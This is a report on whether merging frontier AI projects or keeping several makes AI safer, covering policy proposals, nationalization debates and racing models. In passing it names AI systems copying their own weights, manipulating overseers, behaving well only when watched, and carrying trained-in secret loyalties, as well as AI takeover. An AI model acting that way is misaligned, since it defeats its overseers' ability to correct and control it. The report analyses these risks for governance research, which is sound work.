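# Does centralized or distributed research produce safer frontier AI?

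## What centralized and distributed mean for frontier AI research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. A handful of companies in the United States and China compete to build these systems. Some people who work on AI policy want to merge the work into one national or international project, which could go slowly because it would have no close rival. Others think that several independent developers catch more mistakes, and that one organization's sole control of the technology would be too easy to abuse.

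Centralizing research does not have to slow it down. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes that recommendation and asks how anyone could make such a program safe from the inside. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership for a different reason, distrust of the companies' current owners.

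In this report, a *project* is an organization that trains frontier models and decides for itself how fast to go and what to release. Research is *centralized* when one body decides on speed, release and research direction for all frontier work in a given area. It is *distributed* when several projects decide these things independently, with or without common rules. Whether research counts as centralized can depend on the area considered. If the US government merged the American companies into one program while Chinese companies carried on, research would be centralized within the United States but still distributed worldwide.

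### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as "largely a contest among just three companies": Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceXAI also train large models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power each developer used at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, but the error ranges are wide enough that Google may have been ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware, and Anthropic rents partly from Google, so these competitors are less separate than they appear.

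In China, by contrast, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery firm Meituan. The leading American companies mostly keep their models proprietary, while many Chinese developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computers can run a copy. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. They are still close behind the American companies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a figure of around seven months for the gap between the two countries' best models, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says it could be up to nine months.

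### Four things that "centralized" runs together

Centralizing AI research can mean merging projects or concentrating control over them, and the first doesn't necessarily lead to the second. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues for separating where AI capabilities are located from who has power over them. Brundage would pool many countries' and companies' resources into one civilian effort and spread the decisions about it widely. The model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states fund and run together.

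Who has the power to stop a training run or release a model is therefore a separate question. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a single project that divides this power among countries. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone, but releasing weights or deploying a model would take a two-thirds majority plus the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches, and each founding country would keep one part of the encrypted weights. Contractors, perhaps the same companies that build frontier models now, would do the development work.

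Conversely, several projects could keep competing but each need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) mentions this option. Such an approval requirement is a strong form of a *common rule*, a limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every project while leaving them separate. Finke studies a simpler common rule, a treaty cap on the computing power used to train any one AI. The signatories would raise the cap in steps as conditions were met. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a joint megaproject and multiparty control over risky training runs as separate policy options. It also names the concentration of power as a risk of governing computing power badly.

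How widely findings are shared varies independently of both. Competing companies keep secrets to protect their lead. Brundage observes that one company's publications fairly often surprise researchers at the others, which suggests that each knows things the rest do not. A merger would not automatically end the secrecy. Brundage's own plan includes a trial of *compartmentalization*, which restricts each worker to the information needed for that worker's own task. Algorithmic secrets would be split among the staff so that no single leaker could give away everything, though Brundage concedes that too much splitting might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Companies could also share findings without merging. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketch an AI Safety Project that would pool only safety research, but they note that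 it might struggle to get access to the companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

A single project can also divide its work among teams. Hastings-Woodhouse would give every safety research agenda its own team, because nobody yet knows which agendas will yield results. This allows the project to pursue several approaches at once. It can also create the problems of competition within the project, since the teams may race each other, as Forethought points out.

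Five arrangements come up again and again in the debate. Each has many variants, and the entries below give the usual form.

| Arrangement | Number of projects | Who can stop or release | Sharing of findings | Work inside a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies, as today | Several | Each company, for its own models | Mostly secret in the US; many Chinese developers publish weights | Each company decides |
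| The same companies under a common rule | Several | Each company, within limits that bind all | Secret, apart from what the rule makes them disclose | Each company decides |
| One national project | One at home, rivals abroad | The government or a board with legal authority | Open or need-to-know inside, little outside | One leadership assigns it, perhaps to parallel teams |
| One international project | One among the member states | Member governments, by vote or shared controls | Among members, perhaps in segments | Contractors and sites in several countries |
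| Fully open research | Many | Nobody, once the weights are public | Open to everyone | Anyone can join in |

The categories are less distinct in practice. The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, moves the American companies slightly from the top row toward the one below it. Fully open research, with data, code and failed experiments all public, does not exist at the frontier. The closest thing to it is the open-weight model, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. So if a company holds back a dangerous hacking ability, somebody else may make it permanently public about half a year later.

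Labels are a poor guide to how centralized a proposal is. Brundage uses "CERN for AI" for a plan to merge frontier efforts, while CFG's *CERN for AI* uses it for a large European effort to build Europe's own frontier models, which would give the existing companies one more competitor. If a politician supports a "CERN for AI", you can infer almost nothing about how many projects they want.

### What "safer" means

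Four harms are at stake, and they need separate treatment because the same reform can push them in different directions.

*Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues ends its operators did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the examples of a model copying its own weights off the company's machines or manipulating its overseers, and stresses that this could happen before training is complete. In an *accident*, the operators are still in control, but the system fails at something that matters. Ho and colleagues expect this danger to grow as systems become more capable and people are tempted to use them where failures have serious consequences.

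*Theft or misuse* covers outsiders who steal a model, or who use one they have access to to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. The draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 proposal counts models as secure only if they could not be stolen even through a state-level cyberattack and nobody could realistically alter them to make them unsafe. *Seizure of power* occurs when the system's legitimate owners, whether a company's leadership or a government, use it to take or keep control over everyone else.

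In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) ranks three kinds of Western project on seven properties. The projects are run by private companies, by one national government, or by the United States with its allies. The national project ranks best on security, since a state can impose strict controls on staff, buildings and networks. It ranks worst on the risk that its owner will misuse it, including against democracy at home. Private companies rank worst on security and in the middle on misuse by the owner. On this ranking, a government takeover of the companies would therefore make theft harder and a seizure of power easier.

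The ranking is one author's judgment, made in support of an allied project, which ranks first on five of the seven properties and last on feasibility. It also gives only the order of the options, not the size of the differences between them, so readers can't use it to judge whether a gain in security is worth the added danger. Belfield acknowledges that the field has no consensus on which actors would do best.

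It can be hard to tell whether centralization raises or lowers even a single risk. Forethought's 2024 note observes that one project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but would also be a more valuable target and might draw heavier attacks sooner. Adding up the harms also requires judging how likely and how bad each one is, so two people can agree on every effect of centralization and still disagree about whether it is safer. The note argues tentatively against a single Western project because of the power it would concentrate. However, it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many colleagues' estimates, and acknowledges that a higher figure could reverse its conclusion.

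### Caution and correction

Much of the evidence bears on the four harms only indirectly, through two questions about how a structure works.

Centralization may make it easier to agree on caution. Developers are *racing* when they go faster or spend less on safety than they would if no rival could get ahead. The hoped-for alternative is *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability research so that safety work can catch up. A single project can slow down with one decision, whereas several projects need an agreement and a way to check that everyone is keeping it. But a national project still has rivals abroad, and it may be politically hard to stop if its founders sold it to voters as a race.

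One test of a research structure is whether it makes mistakes easier to find and fix. *Error correction* takes three steps: somebody finds the mistake, the finding reaches a person who can act, and that person acts. A structure can be good at one step and bad at another. Rival companies can supply *independent checks*, which are tests of a claim by people who do not answer to those who made it, but a company that finds a flaw in a competitor's model cannot order the competitor to fix it. Inside one project, a single order is enough, but the finding must first go up the hierarchy, through people who may not want to hear it.

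Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a protected channel for dissent and an emergency line to top decision-makers, modeled on CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the US president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster delivery helps, but it doesn't make anyone notice the problem or act on the message.

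The number of projects can also overstate how many independent checks a problem gets. Teams that share methods, data or assumptions can all make the same mistake, which is called a *correlated error*. For example, five companies that train similar models in similar ways may all miss the same flaw. A project that keeps its methods secret protects the lead that would let it slow down, but it also shuts out outsiders who might have pointed out its mistakes.

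### Why there is no direct test

No frontier model has come from a single national or world project. The developers on Gul's map are companies, though one grew out of a hedge fund and another out of a university. Centralized frontier research therefore has no safety record to compare with that of distributed research.

Public efforts now under way in Europe will not fill the gap. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, offered the winner of a contest up to 2.5% of its computing capacity for a year to train a frontier model. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won in June 2026, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*. Germany's innovation agency is also running a contest, which The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* describes as an attempt to create Europe's first frontier labs. These programs use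 public money to add projects, so if one succeeds, it will provide some evidence about public funding but very little about merging.

A real national project would also provide only limited evidence about whether centralization makes frontier AI safer, because it would be a single case, in one country, at one stage of the technology's development. The worst harms would probably be rare under any structure, so several years without such harm would not prove much.

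That leaves substitutes, each of which captures part of the problem:

- Strategic arguments identify the mechanisms by which structure might matter, but cannot measure them.
- Formal models work out how competitors would behave under stated assumptions about prizes and risks. Change the assumptions and the answer may change.
- Experiments hold the task fixed and vary the structure, which no history can do, at the price of small stakes and short games.
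- Statistics on scientific fields cover thousands of real discoveries. They measure papers and citations, and a wrong paper seldom kills anyone.
- Comparisons of planned and market economies show both structures at full scale, tangled up with everything else that differed between the countries.
- Histories of wartime science, accident records from nuclear power and spaceflight, and programs that set rival teams to work under one roof show people handling secrets, bad news and deadlines when failure was costly.
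- The conduct of AI companies is the only evidence about the right technology, and nearly all of it comes from the top row of the table.

The historical cases need the most care because they are the most vivid. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Belfield similarly objects to comparisons with CERN, which can include adversary states because its research has no significant military uses. Frontier AI has obvious military uses and is well worth stealing, so Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter program as a model, despite its cost overruns. Belfield also finds that the nuclear comparison understates how concentrated the AI supply chain is. Each sensitive good covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A lesson about controlling supplies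 might therefore carry over from nuclear technology to AI even if a lesson about running a secret laboratory does not.

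## The arguments AI strategists give for one project and for several

In a 2024 Forethought note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give the fullest comparison of the two structures and come out tentatively against a single Western project. They ask what would change if the US government merged the American companies, or shut down all but the leader, while Chinese development continued. Their answer depends on racing, security and power, and most other strategists argue about the same three issues. These writers reason from what companies, governments and spies have an interest in doing, so their conclusions depend on their premises, and there are reasonable objections to most of those.

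### Racing, and the power to stop

Strategists who favor a single project argue that competition gives every company some reason to test less than it would like, because a company that delays a model to test it loses customers to one that doesn't. A project without rivals would not have this reason, and its leaders could also stop all work at once. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one list of danger signs that trigger a pause, and keep to it. Competing companies have such lists too, but Anthropic's policy, as of 2025, let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it.

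Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would reduce racing among American companies, but doubt that the effect would be large. Regulation could slow all the companies together, so Hadshar and Davidson compare a merger with well-regulated rivals instead of with the companies as they are today. This comparison favors keeping the companies separate, because it assumes good regulation, which they concede is hard to write for such a young field. Without that regulation, the argument for merging is stronger.

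China makes the argument harder to settle, because a lead over a rival gives a project time for safety work. Suppose the American lead is seven months, and pooling the companies' chips extends it to twelve. The merged project could then spend up to a year on safety work before China caught up. By moving faster early on, it could slow down when AI passes human level and caution matters most.

Hadshar and Davidson see several ways for this to fail. China might merge its own companies in response, and do it more efficiently, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and perhaps less inventive, than the companies it replaced. Their best guess is that the race with China would intensify, though they acknowledge that China might lack the chips to respond.

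Some readers of the note drew the opposite conclusion about bureaucracy. They thought that if merging slows AI research, that may be the best reason to merge. Slower research only helps if no rival is close behind. Others worried that a president could put someone in charge who doesn't believe in the dangers. The power to stop would do little for safety under such a person, who would see no reason to use it.

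### Each project as another chance of disaster

One reader objected that the note had left out a simpler danger. Any project that builds very powerful AI might build a *misaligned* system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend. If one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe, each additional project adds to the risk.

If each project has a probability *p* of disaster, and the projects fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* projects fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, one project carries a 5% risk and five carry about 23%. To bring the total back down to 5%, competition would have to cut each project's risk to about 1%, a fifth of its original level.

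The 5% figure is made up, and it is doubtful that the projects would fail independently. If the five use such similar methods that they all succeed or all fail, five projects are no riskier than one. The argument also assumes that well-behaved systems could not contain a bad one. If they could, extra projects would add systems that help with containment as well as systems that might go wrong. And a merged project would still train many models, each of which might go wrong, so merging reduces the number of chances for disaster only if it means fewer dangerous training runs.

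### Security

The main security argument for merging AI projects is that there would be fewer systems to defend. Hadshar and Davidson reply that only part of the problem shrinks with the number of projects, because the number of employees who might leak and buildings that need guarding depends on total size. A merged project that grew far larger than the old companies combined could have more to protect than they did.

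Critics of having several projects argue that a thief needs only one copy of a model, so several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could provide strong security for every project, or require it.

The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models. The third would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but no company had reached it when Belfield wrote. Holding off a determined state takes the fourth or fifth. Belfield writes that at many government facilities, that kind of security means working in windowless rooms without personal devices, being vetted on finances and sexual preferences, and needing permission to attend conferences abroad. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research, so no company is likely to adopt them unless its competitors must as well. A government could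 solve that problem by merging the companies or by imposing the same rules on all of them.

Even a well-guarded merged project might not keep China out, since China would have the means and the motive to keep attacking such a valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect merging to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China. That protection still matters if stolen models would help small groups build biological weapons, but it does less to preserve the American lead.

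### Rivals as critics

Competition can also reward caution. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and to publish safety research to look more responsible. They may build safer products because customers want them. Hadshar and Davidson call this a race to the top, but say they cannot tell whether it would outweigh the race to the bottom.

Strategists who argue that market pressure makes AI safer add that this depends on customers being able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one. A business will notice if a model deletes its files, but it has no way to notice that a model behaves well only while somebody is watching. Market pressure therefore seems most likely to fix visible, everyday failures, and a loss of control may happen without any such failures beforehand.

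In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on AI risk, points out that a company can refuse to build a product it thinks harmful, but a competitor may build it instead if it is profitable. Exposing a rival's failure does more good than setting an example, because it can lead a regulator to impose rules on every company.

### Power

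Hadshar and Davidson object to merging mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would hold more resources than any company does now, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its abuses. It would also have less reason to sell access to its best systems. Companies sell access because a rival will if they don't, whereas a monopoly could keep its most capable models to itself and leave everyone else far behind. And because a government has limited attention, it would work more closely with one project than with five, which would make the government and the project less independent of each other.

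At worst, a single project could make a coup easier. Somebody inside it might train its models to have *secret loyalties*, hidden dispositions to serve one person or faction. Hadshar and Davidson think rival developers would be best placed to discover them.

Supporters of a merger can reply that good design would limit the danger. For instance, many companies could adapt and sell the project's models, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson consider such protections weaker than real competition, because the government could withdraw them. They have seen no good plan for stopping a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

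The power argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that people stay in control. If AI takes over, it hardly matters how many companies shared power before, so the argument is weaker for anyone who thinks a takeover is likely. Second, starting with several projects may not keep power divided, because a company that automates its own research could pull so far ahead that nobody can resist it. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, OpenAI's chief executive told staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, and in one of them a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on).

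Hadshar and Davidson take that danger seriously and would use rules to reduce it. A leading company might have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. They believe such rules, done well, could make the risk very low. But here they rely on the government to restrain an extremely powerful organization, which they doubt it could do with a merged project.

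### How the balance depends on missing numbers

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging AI projects into one is "probably net bad". This conclusion depends on their view that merging would bring only modest benefits, because regulation could handle most domestic racing and the government could secure several projects. They would change their minds if they saw better designs for a single project, or evidence that regulation cannot work or that only one project can be made secure.

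The disagreement is mostly about how much merging would change each risk. Suppose merging removes a fifth of the risk of losing control of AI but adds two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 5% would expect merging to cut it by one point and should oppose the merger, while someone who puts it at 30% would expect a cut of six points and should support it. The break-even point is 10%. Strategic arguments can show that both effects probably exist, but not whether merging removes a fifth of the first risk or a fiftieth. Hadshar and Davidson have not modeled the trade-off.

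They do reject the claim that centralization is inevitable and that everyone should therefore help design it. They argue that rising training costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but that two developers can split the market and both make money if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly. A government that wants control for military reasons can get it through contracts, as it does with weapons makers.

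Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. Belfield finds disagreement over who should build advanced AI, and at least as much over whether the United States should include its allies. Finke recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to reduce them, but expects many contradictory answers. The results would also depend on which experts were asked. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had never heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and they saw the risks quite differently from those who had.

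### Designs for a safer single project

Hadshar and Davidson suspect that choosing between one project and several matters less than doing either one well. Several writers have tried to design good versions of these structures.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on merging, but proposes seven safety features in case the US government does it. The most detailed ones concern stopping training. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling a designated senior colleague, who would avoid all contact with the model so that it could not talk them out of acting. This is based on the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from higher up.

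The project would also have to stop at fixed points: before training, after the first stage of training, before using a model internally, and before giving it new permissions. At each point the developers would present a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe, and a board of technical experts would have to approve it by a supermajority. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. By contrast, the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject.

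Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a three-person panel from outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal. One team would audit the safety work and another would estimate the risk, so that the people managing the risk would not also be assessing it. The remaining features are a unit to plan for crises with foreign rivals, a laboratory to develop ways of verifying treaties, and limits on research done by AI.

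This plan handles error correction better than most, because people who find a problem can report it to someone who must respond. However, all of its checks are within one government, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the plan's scope. Hastings-Woodhouse also believes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. The plan therefore depends on a government accepting pauses in a project it founded to beat China.

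Belfield would bring allies into the project, partly as a check on the United States. The United States would still make the final decisions, but the allies could complain or withdraw, and several supply things the project would need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. Rivals might also be less afraid of a surprise attack, since one would be hard to plan in secret with many partners. The partnership would begin with one pilot training run and absorb the private projects only after it had proved itself, so companies could keep racing for years.

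Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of its 2026 proposal, models the project's structure on Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in. Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

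The aim is a temporary monopoly that no single country controls. The author thinks a monopoly would make it possible to pause, and that even a few months' pause during very rapid progress could be hugely valuable. The United States alone would have enough votes to block any major decision. The author suspects that it would reject the plan's strongest check, the shared kill switches. The author has also grown more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve the alignment problem.

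Another note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests a narrower monopoly, in which an international project would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and would encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Companies would have less reason to resist the project because they could sell more than under a broader monopoly. The author is unsure whether anyone can cleanly separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones.

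Finke considers a global project as a way out of a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. Once set up, the project could continue frontier work under joint control while the cap still bound everyone else, and its existence would be easy to verify. But it would have little precedent and would require countries to give up much of their independence. If the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could also keep the cap in place by refusing. Finke instead recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it.

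### Designs that keep several projects

Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in AI developers, perhaps up to 20% for any one foreign country, and leaves open whether there should be one company or several. The host government would promise not to seize the companies but could still regulate them and even halt work on more advanced models. Rival powers with a stake in the profits might feel less need to race, although Bostrom doubts this would be enough to make them give up their own projects today.

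Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than nationalization, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. But his estimates of inequality under the two are close. On the Gini index, where 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and an American national project at 0.96. Owning shares also does not guarantee influence. In Bostrom's example, the founders could receive a class of shares carrying 1,000 votes each, which might leave a handful of people in control of a company owned by millions.

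Larsen, Dean and colleagues go much further in *AI 2040*, a scenario for how the world should handle AI smarter than people. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent named after the nuclear doctrine. The plan combines a very strict slowdown with more projects than exist today. Slowing down therefore doesn't logically require a merger, but this plan does require an international agreement far beyond anything governments have accepted so far.

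### The dispute over nationalization in 2026

According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a confrontation in early 2026 between the US Department of War and Anthropic over military use of AI brought state control to wider public attention. Much of the argument since then has been about who should own the companies, which is a separate question from how many there should be.

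Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose waiting until the two companies fail financially, then moving their research to public laboratories and their data centers to something like a public utility. Their argument is about racing, since they hope to replace "perpetually dueling training runs" with cooperation. But they mention that private labs might remain, in which case the race could continue with a public competitor. They also want the most important models to be open, while anyone who supports merging projects for security would want them closed.

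Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should seize the AI companies now and pay the owners nothing. The main reasons are distrust of the owners and the public's inability to tell whether warnings of extinction are honest or a way to inflate share prices. The complaint about the lack of independent checks is fair, but seizure would not supply them. Ackerman is also alarmed that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and nationalization would complete that process unless outsiders gained a right to inspect the work.

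In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI, including "soft" nationalization such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the big AI companies and the Trump administration's reported talks about taking shares. Thierer argues that firms discover which ideas work by competing. If the government owned the companies, officials would make those choices politically, and innovation and free speech would suffer. Thierer prefers general taxes and regulations.

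Thierer and the supporters of merging partly agree about the effects of state control but disagree about whether those effects are good. If state control would slow innovation, people who think AI is advancing too fast may want it for that reason. Thierer's argument is stronger against them when the lost innovation would have been in safety, because a single owner could end an unfashionable line of safety research that a rival would have continued.

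The government might also use the law to merge AI projects without taking ownership of the companies. Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Belfield reads the act mainly as a power to put government orders first. Belfield also expects any seizure to meet strong legal and political opposition, and buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, the act could let the government claim so much of the country's computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but it is unclear whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

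## Models of racing: how the number of developers affects caution

Game theorists have modeled how much safety a developer gives up when it has rivals, which is part of what Hadshar and Davidson left open. Like the strategists, they assume that a company can lose customers by being cautious, a premise that also appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The models describe what developers would do if they calculated perfectly, and experiments can test whether people behave that way.

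Most modelers conclude that a developer is less careful when it has rivals. They disagree about whether a fifth developer adds to the danger and whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress.

### Teams that can skimp on safety

Later modelers often return to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

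A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to a maximum μ, and a higher μ means skill matters more compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if μ is 1 but not much if μ is 10.

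Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew which approach would work. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s*, and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
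- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is below *en*, and zero otherwise. If μ and *e* are both 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

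More rivals add danger here because they reduce a team's expected loss from cutting corners without changing its gain. A team with many rivals will probably not win, so it expects its own recklessness will seldom matter.

### When five teams are safer than two

The effect can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Weaker teams therefore take risks that stronger teams don't need to take.

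When *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, a team is fully safe once its capability reaches 1.5 if there are two teams, or 3 if there are five. A team of middling ability is therefore more reckless with four rivals than with one. Yet the probability of disaster is lower with five teams, at about 4.0%, than with two, at about 4.7%.

This is because the winner is now the best of five teams instead of the better of two, so it is usually strong. The winner falls short of full safety more often with five teams (24% of the time, against 14% with two), but usually by less. When it falls short, the chance of disaster averages one in six with five teams and one in three with two.

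This is a weak argument for having more developers. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, where the risk has already fallen to about 5%. At μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

The exception also disappears if every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, because with any more safety than that the runner-up would find it worthwhile to compete. More teams usually mean a smaller lead, and so less safety. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

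| What each team knows | Two teams (μ = 1, *e* = 1) | Five teams (μ = 1, *e* = 1) | Two teams (μ = 4, *e* = 0.5) | Five teams (μ = 4, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They write that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget how capable the others were.

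### Why two might be the worst number

In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every developer uses its technology and that the most reckless one can destroy everybody. Developers choose how far to loosen the restrictions on their systems. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe.

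A developer that is stricter than the loosest one gains by loosening its restrictions to match, because its extra caution doesn't reduce the danger. All developers therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the developer that most wants to win. Dropping all restrictions is always a possible outcome, because one developer's caution protects nobody if all the others have dropped their restrictions.

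When the prize is small compared with the harm, the temptation to take slightly more risk than the others is roughly proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This fraction is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. It falls because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more developers. A lone developer would therefore be the most careful, two would be the least careful, and each additional rival would make developers slightly more careful. According to Polborn's formula, this ordering holds as long as the developer keenest to win would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would gain more, three developers would be less careful than two.

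If the United States and China each merged their AI companies, leaving two projects, the result would be the worst case in Polborn's model. In most versions of Armstrong's model, the same mergers would make the world safer. I would not put much weight on the exact ranking in either model, but they show that an argument for having only one developer does not automatically support having fewer developers.

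### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

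Once a market exceeds a critical size, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, but firms still race to achieve it.

A firm can rationally race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose, as an invented example, that winning safely is worth 100 to the firm, a catastrophe is worth −300, and whoever builds AGI first has a 30% chance of causing one. Building it first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so the firm would prefer that nobody did. But if it drops out and a rival builds AGI with the same risk, the firm faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. That is worth 0.3 × −300 = −90, so the firm races.

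Dziuda gives this explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. It would help explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since these would reduce the pressure to cut safety.

The critical size also affects what a government should do about computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes catastrophe more likely in a crowded market, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can use the extra resources to increase both speed and safety. Restricting chips could therefore backfire if a merger has left few firms in the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a cautious public project can help in some cases, so how cautious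 a new developer is can matter more than the increase in the number of developers.

### Putting numbers on the race

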